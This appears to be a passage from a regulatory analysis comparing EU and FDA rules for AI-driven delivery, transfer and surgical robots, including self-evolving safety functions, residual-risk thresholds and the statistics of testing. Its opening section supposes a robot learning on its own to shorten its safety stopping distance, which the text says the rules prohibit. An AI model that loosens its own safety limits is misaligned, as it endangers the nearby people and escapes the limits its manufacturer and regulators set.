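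Section 1.2.1 requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. Suppose the delivery robot stops whenever a person comes within 50 centimetres. After months of nurses stepping around it, the robot might learn that stopping at 20 centimetres saves time and has never hurt anyone. The robot may still learn a faster route, but it may shorten its stopping distance only if the shorter distance is also safe.

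Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their "defined task and movement space" and be correctable at all times. Their control systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year in case an authority asks for proof of conformity.

These rules do not limit how often a robot may be wrong. A robot can stay on its task and in its corridor and still fail to recognise a patient lying on the floor. Section 1.2.1, however, requires that errors in the control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations". Read literally, this allows no such mistakes, a standard that a trained network is unlikely ever to meet. Annex III allows for this by requiring the manufacturer only to approach an objective "as far as possible" when the state of the art makes it unachievable.

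"As far as possible" is probably more lenient in the machinery rules than in the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Under recital 49, makers should apply the machinery requirements with regard to "technical and economic requirements", whereas the MDR's recitals no longer mention economic considerations. The maker of a delivery robot therefore has some legal support for omitting a second camera because of its price, but the maker of a transfer robot does not. The recital gives no cost-benefit ratio like those of Britain's HSE, so it is unclear how expensive the camera would have to be to justify omitting it.

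Under section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, makers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is a problem for any robot whose safety depends on a carer watching every lift. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond appropriately to people's words, gestures and movements, and must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. The annex defines operators as those who install, run, adjust, clean, repair or move the machine. A visitor in the corridor is only an "exposed person", so the robot must respond to her but need not tell her its planned actions.

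### Networks frozen before sale

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that most machine-learning models run with fixed parameters once in use and only a small subset of AI applications keep learning. Few robots will need the new review if items 5 and 6 exclude models with fixed parameters, but nearly every robot with a learned safety function will need it if those models are included.

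On the narrow reading, behaviour evolves by itself only if it can change after the sale. This is the ordinary meaning of the words, and Annex III similarly refers to an "intended evolution" during the machine's lifecycle. Recital 55 adds that the rules on outside review should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving", which describes a frozen network from the day the maker fixes its parameters. The recital's history also gives the narrow reading some support. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the compromise text that member states endorsed that January, contains it as an inserted recital, 46c, so negotiators deliberately confined outside review to part of the software that performs safety functions.

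Intertek prefers a broad reading, which it calls "capability-based", under which a system that adapted its behaviour through training before sale would still count as self-evolving. *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, from the Danish Technological Institute (DTI), adopts a similar working definition. The definition covers software that uses machine learning and operates on generalisations from data, whether the training takes place before or during use. DTI's certification body is a notified body under the old machinery directive, so its view has some practical influence. Both organisations stand to gain from a rule that sends more machines to outside reviewers.

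The legislators' reasons support the broad reading better than their wording does. A frozen network depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one that keeps learning. Recital 55 excludes software that both cannot learn and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, and a trained network arguably does not meet the second condition. The narrow reading would also be easy to exploit. A manufacturer could retrain its network at headquarters every month and send the new version to every robot. The robots' behaviour would change as much as if they had learned on the ward, but the narrow reading would not cover them because no robot would have evolved by itself.

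Freezing a network makes a difference to safety because the maker can test the exact version it sells, and the results remain relevant as long as the robot's surroundings stay the same. A continuously learning network may change after testing, before the robot meets its first resident. Legislators could reasonably have decided that only the changing network needs an outside reviewer, though they could have written the rule more clearly.

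The Commission has not yet settled the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a trade page updated in November 2026, the Commission has published four chapters of its own guide to the regulation. One covers section 1.2.1, but only the parts on external influences and logs of software versions. The guide's editorial group has not fully approved the draft on AI-based safety functions. Until that guidance appears, a maker that relies on the narrow reading risks having to withdraw its robot if an authority disagrees, so seeking a review is safer. Even once published, the guide will not be binding.

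### The AI Act's duty to judge residual risk

The AI Act places its main product-safety duties on high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that requires third-party conformity assessment, or a safety component of such a product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined "safety component" for this purpose. The term covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure endangers people.

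The AI Act defines a safety component more broadly than the Machinery Regulation defines a safety function. A learned model that guides a surgical robot's blade is a safety component under the AI Act because its failure could kill the patient, even though the model is not a protective measure. Software used solely for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

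Article 9 of the AI Act, in the Council of the European Union's 2024 text, requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the robot's maker, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, which would include most nursing home residents.

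Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. The article sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so the provider must choose its own before testing. Unlike the MDR, it does not tell the provider to weigh risk against benefit.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots each have to stop for 200 people a day, which makes 73 million required stops a year across the fleet, and 1 in 100 missed stops injures someone.

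| Maker's threshold for missing a person | Missed stops per year | Injuries per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,300 | 73 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 730 | 7.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 73 | 0.73 |

A maker could set any of these thresholds in advance and pass its own test. A notified body would presumably object to 73 injuries a year, but Article 9 gives no figure, so the body would have to base its objection on product standards, comparable robots or its own judgement.

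### Why machinery moved to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products covered by Section A laws. For products covered by Section B laws, only a few provisions apply, mainly the classification rule and rules on testing in real conditions, and the remaining requirements have to be introduced through the product law. Machinery and medical devices were both originally in Section A, but Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

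According to Recital 42, applying both laws to the same machine might lead to overlaps. Article 3 therefore requires the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, so that protection is not lowered. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission must add them through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block, and the requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards.

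The Commission must reflect Article 9, among other rules, so machinery law should gain a requirement that residual risk be judged acceptable. Article 3 does not require the Commission to set a threshold for acceptability. From January 2027 to August 2028, a delivery robot with a self-evolving stop function will need a notified body's review but may not yet be subject to any of the AI requirements.

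The dispute over frozen networks also affects whether the new requirements apply, because they will cover only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), which depends on whether the product requires third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, a delivery robot with a built-in frozen network does not need a notified body under items 5 and 6. Unless some other rule requires one, its stop function is then not high-risk, and the maker avoids both the outside review and the duty to judge residual risk acceptable.

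The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems under Section A, including hospitals, to assign oversight of those systems to competent people. The Commission does not have to carry this duty over into machinery law. A hospital would therefore have it for a surgical robot but not for a delivery robot, except where workplace law requires something similar.

### Whether medical devices should follow

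The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR, COM(2025) 1023, would move medical devices to Section B as well. Parliament has not yet voted on its position, so devices remain in Section A for now. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, supports the move, while Health Action International, a health policy campaign group, opposes it.

The AI Act duplicates parts of the MDR, which already requires risk management and monitoring after sale, and under which a notified body examines most devices above class I. But the two laws differ on when a maker may stop reducing risk. Suppose a surgical robot's maker could program it to halt whenever its vision model's output is slightly uncertain. This is technically feasible and would prevent some wrong cuts, but frequent halts would keep patients under anaesthetic for longer. The MDR allows the maker to reject the change if it worsens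 the balance of benefit and risk. Article 9 of the AI Act has no such exception, although the maker could argue that the delays are themselves a risk it has to reduce.

Opponents can reply that device law was not written for these systems. Recital 37 of Regulation 2026/1744 lists the risks that the AI Act addresses, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and lack of transparency. The MDR's general duty to reduce risk covers harm from all of them, but it does not specify how a maker should choose training data or how much of a model's output a surgeon must be able to understand. After a move to Section B, patients would depend on the Commission to write such rules into device law, as it must now do for machinery.

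As a compromise, Regulation 2026/1744 requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because a Section A law already provides equal or better protection. The limits may not reduce overall protection. This could remove much of the duplication without moving medical devices out of Section A, which weakens the case for moving them compared with 2025. If legislators move them anyway, the revised MDR will need an instruction as specific as the one in Article 3, with a deadline. Otherwise, a learned model in an operating theatre could be subject to fewer AI-specific requirements than one in a linen robot.

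### The same stop function in three robots

Suppose a company develops a camera-based function that recognises people and stops the machine. It builds the function into a delivery robot, a surgical robot and a patient-transfer robot. The surgical robot is class IIa or higher, and the transfer robot is class I, like an ordinary hoist.

| Robot | Outside review if the function keeps learning | Outside review if the maker freezes it | AI Act duty on residual risk |
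|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Yes, of the stop function | Disputed | Through machinery law by 2 August 2028, if outside review is compulsory |
| Surgical | Yes, as part of the device | Yes, as part of the device | Directly, from 2 August 2028 |
| Transfer, class I | No | No | None |

A notified body must assess the surgical robot because of its class, whatever its software does. From August 2028, the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. Models already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

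The transfer robot needs no outside review even if its stop function keeps learning while it lifts residents. Under Article 1(12) of the MDR, it must still meet any machinery requirement that is more specific than the MDR's design rules. The ban on self-taught changes to safety limits in section 1.2.1 is probably one such requirement, since the MDR has no close equivalent. But Article 1(12) brings in only the essential requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, not Annex I, which makes review by a notified body compulsory. The stop function is also not high-risk under the AI Act, because a class I device normally requires no third-party assessment.

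The Machinery Regulation's rule on outside review probably doesn't apply to medical devices with self-evolving safety functions. Article 1(12) of the MDR brings in the essential requirements of machinery law, which would hardly be necessary if the whole regulation applied anyway. The Commission also took the view in 2009 that a device goes through a single conformity assessment, under device law. There is a reasonable argument on the other side, because the Machinery Regulation gives way to more specific EU law only "to the extent that" the other law covers the same risks. If the MDR has nothing specific on self-evolving safety functions, machinery law might still govern them.

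Adding a scale to the transfer robot might change the result. A notified body would have to check the scale, so the robot would be a product that requires third-party assessment, and its stop function could arguably become high-risk under the AI Act. Regulation 2026/1744 excludes assessments required solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, but this exclusion might not cover the scale, because a wrong weight can lead to a wrong dose of medicine. It is hard to see why a built-in scale should determine whether someone has to judge the risk of a learned stop function acceptable.

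The intended purpose matters even more. A warehouse arm whose stop function keeps learning must have a notified body's review if it is sold for lifting crates, but not if it is sold with a padded cradle for disabled residents, because it is then a class I device. Closing this gap would probably require changing the MDR's classification rules, because adding products to the Machinery Regulation's Annex I would not affect a device that follows the MDR's procedure.

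## How the FDA weighs benefit and risk without a fixed threshold

The FDA has no numerical limit on how often a care robot may injure someone. For the riskiest devices, it asks whether the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. For most surgical robots, it asks whether the new device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Whether a robot passes can therefore depend on its route to market and, if it is judged by comparison, on which older device the maker picks.

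### Classes and routes

US law divides devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). All devices must meet general controls, such as registration and quality-system rules. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for specific device types and which may include performance tests or warnings. Class III devices normally need approval based on their own evidence.

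Device makers usually take one of three routes through FDA review before sale. In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The De Novo route is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, usually with special controls, and the device can serve as a predicate for later ones. Premarket approval (PMA), the route for class III devices, requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials. Agler also lists an exemption for devices that would treat fewer than 8,000 US patients a year,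 for which the maker only has to show that the probable benefit outweighs the risk.

Many simpler devices skip all of these routes. Battery-powered patient lifts are in class I (21 CFR 880.5510) and mains-powered ones are in class II (880.5500), but both are exempt from 510(k) review. The exemption does not cover a lift that uses a fundamentally different technology from lifts already on sale. A transfer robot that decides for itself how to hold a resident probably falls outside it, so the FDA would have to review the robot. The EU's fallback rule for powered devices, under which the robot's maker might hope for class I, has no such limit.

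### What reasonable assurance means

Under 21 CFR 860.7, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits to health outweigh any probable risks, provided people use it as intended and with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show the absence of "unreasonable risk". A device is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. Valid evidence ranges from controlled trials to well-documented case histories, but excludes isolated case reports and unsupported opinion.

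The FDA's guidance on benefit-risk determinations for PMA and De Novo, last revised in 2019, lists the factors reviewers consider. The right-hand column below shows how the main factors apply to the hypothetical transfer robot.

| Factor | Question for the transfer robot |
|---|---|
| Type, size, probability and duration of benefit | Do residents get out of bed more often, and for how long does that last? |
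| Severity, number, probability and duration of harms | How often does a lift cause a bruise, a broken hip or a death? |
| Uncertainty | How many lifts did the maker test, and were the people as frail as real residents? |
| Patients' views | Would residents accept a small risk of a fall in return for not waiting for two carers? |
| Alternatives | How safe is an ordinary hoist? |
| Risk mitigation | Would training, or excluding some residents, reduce the harm? |
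| Data after sale | Could a later study settle what remains unknown? |

The guidance gives no weights for these factors, so two careful reviewers could read the same file and disagree.

The list does not include price. The US test resembles the EU's in this respect, but it does not require the maker to keep reducing risk "as far as possible". EU device law requires the second arm sensor, for example, though ALARP probably does not. Under 860.7, the benefits of 2.92 million lifts a year would very likely outweigh the risks with or without the sensor, so the maker could leave it out unless a reviewer thought the risk unreasonable without it. Selvey's complaint that the hearing-aid company used large benefits to excuse an avoidable harm applies here with some force.

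Uncertainty is a separate factor because a low estimate of harm from 200 lifts is much weaker evidence than the same estimate from 200,000. The FDA will sometimes accept more uncertainty before sale, particularly for breakthrough devices and small groups of patients. MedTech Dive reported objections to the FDA's guidance on this. AdvaMed, the US device industry's trade association, noted the heavy focus on those special cases, and the agency mostly passed over a call for more detail on routine submissions. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, saw "clear stepping stones to reduced regulatory standards". The case for accepting more uncertainty about a transfer robot would be weak, since nursing homes already have hoists.

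Patient preference information is the closest the FDA comes to a numerical threshold. Researchers can ask residents how large a risk of a broken hip they would accept in exchange for getting up when they like. If most would accept 1 in 100,000 per lift, a robot that breaks one hip per million lifts is well within their limit. But that limit comes from the people who answered, and residents with dementia may be unable to answer. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA's final guidance on preference information, issued in August 2016, applies only to premarket submissions. The agency published a draft revision in September 2024.

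The FDA recognises ISO 14971, so a manufacturer can declare that it followed the standard. This gives reviewers a familiar account of the hazards, the risk estimates and the measures taken. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality-system rules have also incorporated ISO 13485, a quality standard that refers device makers to ISO 14971. Recognition does not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the manufacturer writes its own criteria under ISO 14971. The FDA still makes its own comparison or weighs the benefits itself.

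### How the route sets the tolerable risk

If the transfer robot broke two hips in every million lifts, twice the rate assumed so far, the fleet of 1,000 robots would break about six a year.

| Route | What sets the tolerable risk | Result for this robot |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The predicate's safety record | Fails against a predicate that breaks one hip per million lifts; passes against one that breaks three |
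| De Novo | Whether special controls can keep the risk in check | Passes if it meets tests that the FDA specifies, such as holding a test dummy after a power cut |
| PMA | The maker's own evidence | Passes if the benefits shown in trials outweigh six broken hips a year |

Under the 510(k) pathway, the maker chooses the predicate. It can pick one that is many years old, provided that device was lawfully marketed and the FDA has not removed it for safety reasons. Even after a competitor sells a safer robot, the maker can usually still compare its product with the older device, whereas in the EU the safer robot would change the state of the art. Since few predicates have a reliable injury rate per million uses, the comparison rests mostly on bench tests and design features.

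Special controls have a different weakness because they typically specify the kind of evidence a manufacturer must supply but leave many of the acceptance criteria to be settled in each submission. They do bind every later device of that type, so a good set written for the first transfer robot would also protect residents from unsafe later ones.

A PMA comes closest to judging the robot on its own merits, but it is also the slowest and most expensive route. Detecting two broken hips per million lifts would take an enormous trial, so even in a PMA, reviewers would be weighing an estimate of that risk.

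### A camera that moves by itself

Moon Surgical's Maestro, whose camera follows a chosen instrument, came to market through a 510(k) (K242323), which compares a new device with an older one, called the predicate. The FDA therefore had to decide whether Maestro was as safe and effective as its predicate, but not what rate of tracking errors is acceptable in itself.

A tracking error does not always cause harm, but it can if, for example, the instrument slips out of the picture and the surgeon keeps cutting. Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot's software loses the instrument in 1 operation in 20, and that the surgeon then injures the patient 1 time in 1,000. The risk of injury is 1 in 20,000 operations. If a human assistant holding the camera loses the instrument once in every operation, with the same chance of injury, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The robot would be riskier than the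 assistant only if surgeons who had come to trust it were more than twenty times as likely to cut without seeing the instrument.

A human assistant cannot be a predicate, because a predicate has to be a device. A camera that steers itself can fail in a way that a robotic camera holder steered by the surgeon cannot. The FDA can consider offsetting benefits when technologies differ, and it has had guidance on doing so in 510(k) reviews since 2018. Still, the best argument for an autonomous robot is often that it makes fewer mistakes than a tired person, and that argument is awkward to make in a review based on comparison with older devices.

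Agler compares Maestro with a function in Covidien's Touch Surgery Aide software (K253984). That function also recognises and tracks instruments, but it only marks on the screen where an instrument left the view, and a person then moves the camera. The same recognition error would put a misleading mark on the screen in Touch Surgery Aide and cause an unwanted movement in Maestro. Both products have 510(k) numbers, so one can infer little from that route alone about how much a device does by itself.

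### From 49 surgical robots to more than 50 systems

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee et al., 2024) identified 49 surgical robots cleared since 2015, based on a search of FDA databases in December 2023. It graded 86% at Level 1 (robot assistance) and 6%, or three robots, at Level 3 (conditional autonomy). The scale starts at Level 1, so it has no grade for a robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements. The FDA listed only two of the 49 as having machine learning, although more companies claimed it in their marketing. Most of the robots came through the 510(k) pathway, with a growing number through De Novo.

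That count is now out of date. By December 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The two totals may use different definitions, so the difference between them can't be taken as a measure of growth. Maestro's self-moving camera is among the later clearances. In *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, Kelly (2026) describes a steady stream of new systems, many of them competing with Intuitive, the maker of the da Vinci robots.

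More autonomous machines are in development. Medmarc, an insurer, reports in *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) that the US health research agency ARPA-H will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some that would treat strokes from inside blood vessels. Such a robot would have few close predicates.

### When autonomy changes the class

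FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices*, a notice for a 2015 workshop, put such devices, which a surgeon controlled, in class II. Agler warns that adding autonomy may change the class, and that a device once in class II may then need premarket approval (PMA). This follows from the 510(k) test, under which the older robot no longer works as a predicate if the autonomous function gives the new robot a new intended use or raises different questions of safety. A device without a predicate starts in class III, and the maker must either seek PMA or persuade the FDA, through De Novo, that special controls are enough.

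Her list of possible new risks suggests what those different questions might be. It includes errors that nobody can interrupt in time, users who trust the machine too much or stop paying attention, and users who distrust it and reject its help. She also mentions direct harms, including uncontrolled bleeding and wrong doses of a drug. A system may also fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or a sudden change in the patient. The transfer robot, for example, could continue a planned lift after the resident has fainted.

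Agler lists human factors testing, bench tests, animal and clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, and algorithm validation as possible mitigations. These all measure risk, but they reduce it only if the maker changes the design or the instructions in response, for example after a test shows that carers doze off during lifts.

SAGES, a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues more broadly in a white paper that the device classes were designed for products with fixed functions and fit poorly with instruments that combine hardware, software and AI. That is a fair criticism of the names of the classes, but the 510(k) test already gives reviewers a reason to stop an autonomous robot if they find that it raises different questions. Such a finding is harder to make when autonomy grows in small steps, each of which looks much like the last.

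### Chains of predicates

Each cleared device can become a predicate for the next, so small losses of safety could add up. If ten successive generations of transfer robot each caused 10% more hip fractures than the one before, the last would cause 2.6 times as many as the original. The fleet's annual total would rise from 2.9 to between seven and eight. The first increase, to 3.2, would be too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation, as would most of the others.

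Intended uses can also change over time. On 15 December 2025 the FDA cleared Intuitive's da Vinci SP robot for nipple-sparing mastectomy, an operation that removes breast tissue but leaves the nipple and surrounding skin. In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) placed the robot in class II and found it substantially equivalent. According to the public summary reproduced by Innolitics, a consultancy, the submission changed only the labelling, not the device.

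Two months later, the Amy J. Reed Collaborative, which campaigns for safer devices, asked the FDA in its *Citizen Petition* (2026) to remove the operation from the robot's label until long-term data showed that cancer outcomes were no worse. The petition draws on the FDA's own *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy*, which had told patients that the safety and effectiveness of such robots in mastectomy "have not been established". When the agency updated that warning, RAPS reported that Intuitive was running a trial of preventive mastectomy with FDA permission. In Northeastern Law's *Amy J. Reed Collaborative/HARMS Petitions FDA to Rescind Robotic Mastectomy Clearance* (2026), one petitioner, Hooman Noorchashm, calls the clearance "either a significant regulatory error or fraud", and the other, David Simon, objects that the FDA acted without complete data from the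 trial. congress.wiki's *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675* (2026) lists the petition's docket as open.

The opposing view predates the petition. At an FDA meeting in 2015, participants argued that the agency should regulate surgical robots like any other surgical tool, according to Medtech Insight's *Regulate Robotic Surgery Devices By Function, Not Indication, Stakeholders Tell FDA* (2015). The FDA does not ask scalpel makers, for example, to prove that cancer stays away after each operation a surgeon might perform with a scalpel. Shapiro and Mullen (2021), in *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, complained that the agency was treating the robots almost as therapies responsible for long-term results.

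This reply is convincing for a robot that only follows the surgeon's hands, because the surgeon decides what to remove. It is less convincing if working through the robot affects how much tissue the surgeon can see or reach, which a trial would need to test. It is mostly unconvincing when the robot itself chooses where to cut, since the result then depends directly on the device. The mastectomy case is narrower than the general objection about drift, because it concerns a new use for an unchanged machine and does not show a line of robots becoming gradually more dangerous.

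Risk can also drift downward. If each generation caused 10% fewer hip fractures, the tenth successor would cause about a third as many as the original. The outcome depends on which predicates makers choose and how closely reviewers look. The FDA has tried to influence the choice. Its September 2023 draft guidance on predicates, one of three drafts covered in Medtech Insight's *FDA Issues Three Draft Guidance Documents*, encouraged makers to prefer predicates without known safety problems or design-related recalls. It did not require them to use the safest device available, which would have been the more direct remedy.

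### The September 2026 draft and the December workshop

In September 2026 the FDA issued a 50-page draft guidance on what makers of robotically assisted surgical devices should submit. According to Kelly, its subjects include system stability, delays between command and movement, control of the instruments' position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training. Medmarc believes it is the first formal guidance on surgical robots from the FDA's device centre, more than thirty years after such systems first appeared in US hospitals.

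The draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, though the FDA notes that some of the draft's recommendations may be relevant to them. Under the scope as Medmarc describes it, a robot like Maestro is hard to classify because a surgeon supervises it but the camera moves by itself. A maker adding one autonomous function to a conventional robot could reasonably wonder whether the draft still applies.

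Industry and patient groups asked the FDA for narrower cybersecurity requirements in its robotic surgery guidance, consistency with other FDA guidance, and answers about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. In a letter of 23 November, listed by Targeted News Service, AdvaMed asked for guidance that was more risk-based and less prescriptive. That request is easier to support for surgeon-controlled robots, which have a long record, than for autonomous ones, with which reviewers have little experience. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that guidance on surgical robots is among the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

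The agency addressed the excluded robots at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) gives the aim as learning from makers, clinicians and patients to support the evaluation of benefits and risks. The planned topics included terminology, technical questions and policy for devices not yet on sale. For now, makers of autonomous robots have the general benefit-risk factors and any advice the FDA gives them in private meetings to guide them. Agler urges companies to request these meetings early.

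### A risk grid for generative AI

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 goes further into autonomy, though it concerns devices that use generative AI. These could include a future transfer robot that takes spoken requests and plans its own movements with a large model. The paper places each function on two axes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists four steps on the first axis: non-directive information, information that directs an action, supervised autonomous action and fully autonomous action. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk generally rises along both axes, according to a summary by the law firm Covington (2026).

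Neither axis measures how often the output is wrong. A transfer robot that misjudges one lift in a hundred would sit in the same place on the grid as one that misjudges one in a million, because both act under supervision and could break a hip. The position determines how much evidence the maker should provide, and that evidence then has to establish the error rate. This is a sensible use of a grid as long as a position on it is not treated as a finding that the risk is acceptable.

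The FDA is considering an approach to evidence modelled on how hospitals assess clinicians. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that makers would first run benchmark tests of knowledge, safety behaviour and, for systems that act in several steps, safe planning, then confirm the results in clinical conditions. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a live setting without affecting care. This suits software that gives advice better than it suits a robot. A transfer robot's camera model could watch carers lift residents for months, but the robot's arms would never touch anyone, so the maker would learn nothing about how a frightened resident reacts to being held by the robot.

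The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty about benefit and risk before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards, with predetermined change control plans as one way to manage later changes. Four months earlier, the FDA had been less willing to rely on monitoring. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency refused in April to exempt certain radiology software from 510(k) review, citing variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The two positions are compatible, because the approach raised in August would keep review before sale and change only how much must be known by then. But if monitoring is too weak to replace review of radiology software, it is also a doubtful substitute for evidence about a care robot that can drop someone.

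None of this is binding yet, because the paper is not even draft guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, and the FDA left open whether it would need new legal powers.

### Robots outside the FDA's remit

The FDA does not review hospital delivery robots because they have no medical purpose. In the United States, they are covered mainly by workplace safety law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces that law by regulating the hospital as an employer, but it does not clear robots before sale. From January 2027, the EU will require a notified body to review a delivery robot that teaches itself when to stop for people. The same robot could enter an American hospital without any federal agency examining its stop function.

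Agler describes two more limits on what the FDA regulates. The agency does not actively regulate low-risk wellness products, such as sleep trackers and stress-management apps, as long as makers don't market them for diagnosing or treating disease. A companion robot that coached a resident on sleeping habits might qualify, but it would become a medical device if the maker advertised it as detecting sleep apnoea. Some software that advises health professionals also falls outside the definition of a device if they can independently check the basis of its recommendations. A transfer robot fits neither exception because it lifts people who cannot lift themselves, and it may already have lifted the resident by the time a carer has checked its reasoning.

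## How much testing a small harm probability requires

A series of transfers without a fracture can rule out a high fracture rate, but it cannot prove that a robot will never break a patient's hip. By the rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the hypothetical transfer robot's fracture rate is below one in a million would therefore take about 3 million transfers without a fracture, which the maker could hardly complete before sale.

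### The rule of three

Suppose every trial fails with the same probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a long clean run unlikely, so the upper limit is the value of *p* at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the failure probability were any higher, a run this long without a failure would happen less than 1 time in 20. The probability that the robot meets its target also depends on what the maker knew before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

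Each transfer robot makes 2,920 transfers a year.

| Claim to support | Transfers without the event | Robot-years |
|---|---|---|
| At most one slip in 10,000 transfers | 30,000 | 10 |
| At most one hip fracture in a million transfers | 3 million | 1,030 |
| At most 0.00001 fatal crushings per robot-year | 876 million | 300,000 |

Ten robots could complete the test for slips in a year. The whole fleet of 1,000 would need just over a year to complete the test for fractures and three centuries to complete the test for fatal crushings.

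A robot also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that breaks one hip per million transfers has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million without a fracture, while one ten times safer has a 74% chance. A test planned to allow one fracture would need about 4.7 million transfers to support the same claim.

### When the trials do not count in full

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Ten robots that each serve four residents would make about 30,000 transfers a year but lift only 40 different people, each about 730 times. If slips depend mainly on a resident's build, lifting the same person again adds little information. The effective sample size is then closer to 40, and a year without slips could rule out only that the robot has trouble holding more than about 7% of residents.

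The robot must also stay the same throughout the test, so its grip model cannot be updated during it. The test conditions must match the conditions of use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that nobody could yet predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Thirty thousand lifts of a mannequin on a level laboratory floor are therefore weak evidence of how safely the robot will lift a frightened resident in a cramped bedroom.

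### Counting slips instead of fractures

Testing becomes feasible if the maker tests only for slips (*P1*), which takes 30,000 transfers, and estimates the probability that a slip breaks a hip (*P2*) from clinical data on falls. If *P2* is 1 in 100, as before, this supports the same fracture rate with a hundredth of the transfers needed to test for fractures directly.

The reduction in testing depends on the clinical data. Suppose the 1 in 100 comes from 3 fractures among 300 recorded falls from hoists. By reasoning similar to the rule of three, the true figure could be as high as 2.6%. Multiplying the two upper limits gives 2.6 fractures per million transfers, or between seven and eight a year across the fleet instead of three.

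A larger problem is that the recorded falls may differ from the robot's slips. If the grip model fails mostly on very thin residents, who may also have the most brittle bones, a slip might break a hip 1 time in 10. The fracture rate would then be ten times the target, even though the test of *P1* was sound. The maker also needs to detect every slip during the test, including harmless ones. The calculation covers only fractures caused by slips, so the risk of an arm squeezing too hard needs its own *P1* and *P2*.

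### Eight gallbladders out of eight

Published tests of autonomous surgical robots are far smaller than this. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that clips and cuts the duct and artery of a gallbladder, one part of the operation to remove it. In tests on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which were in its training data, the robot succeeded every time without human intervention.

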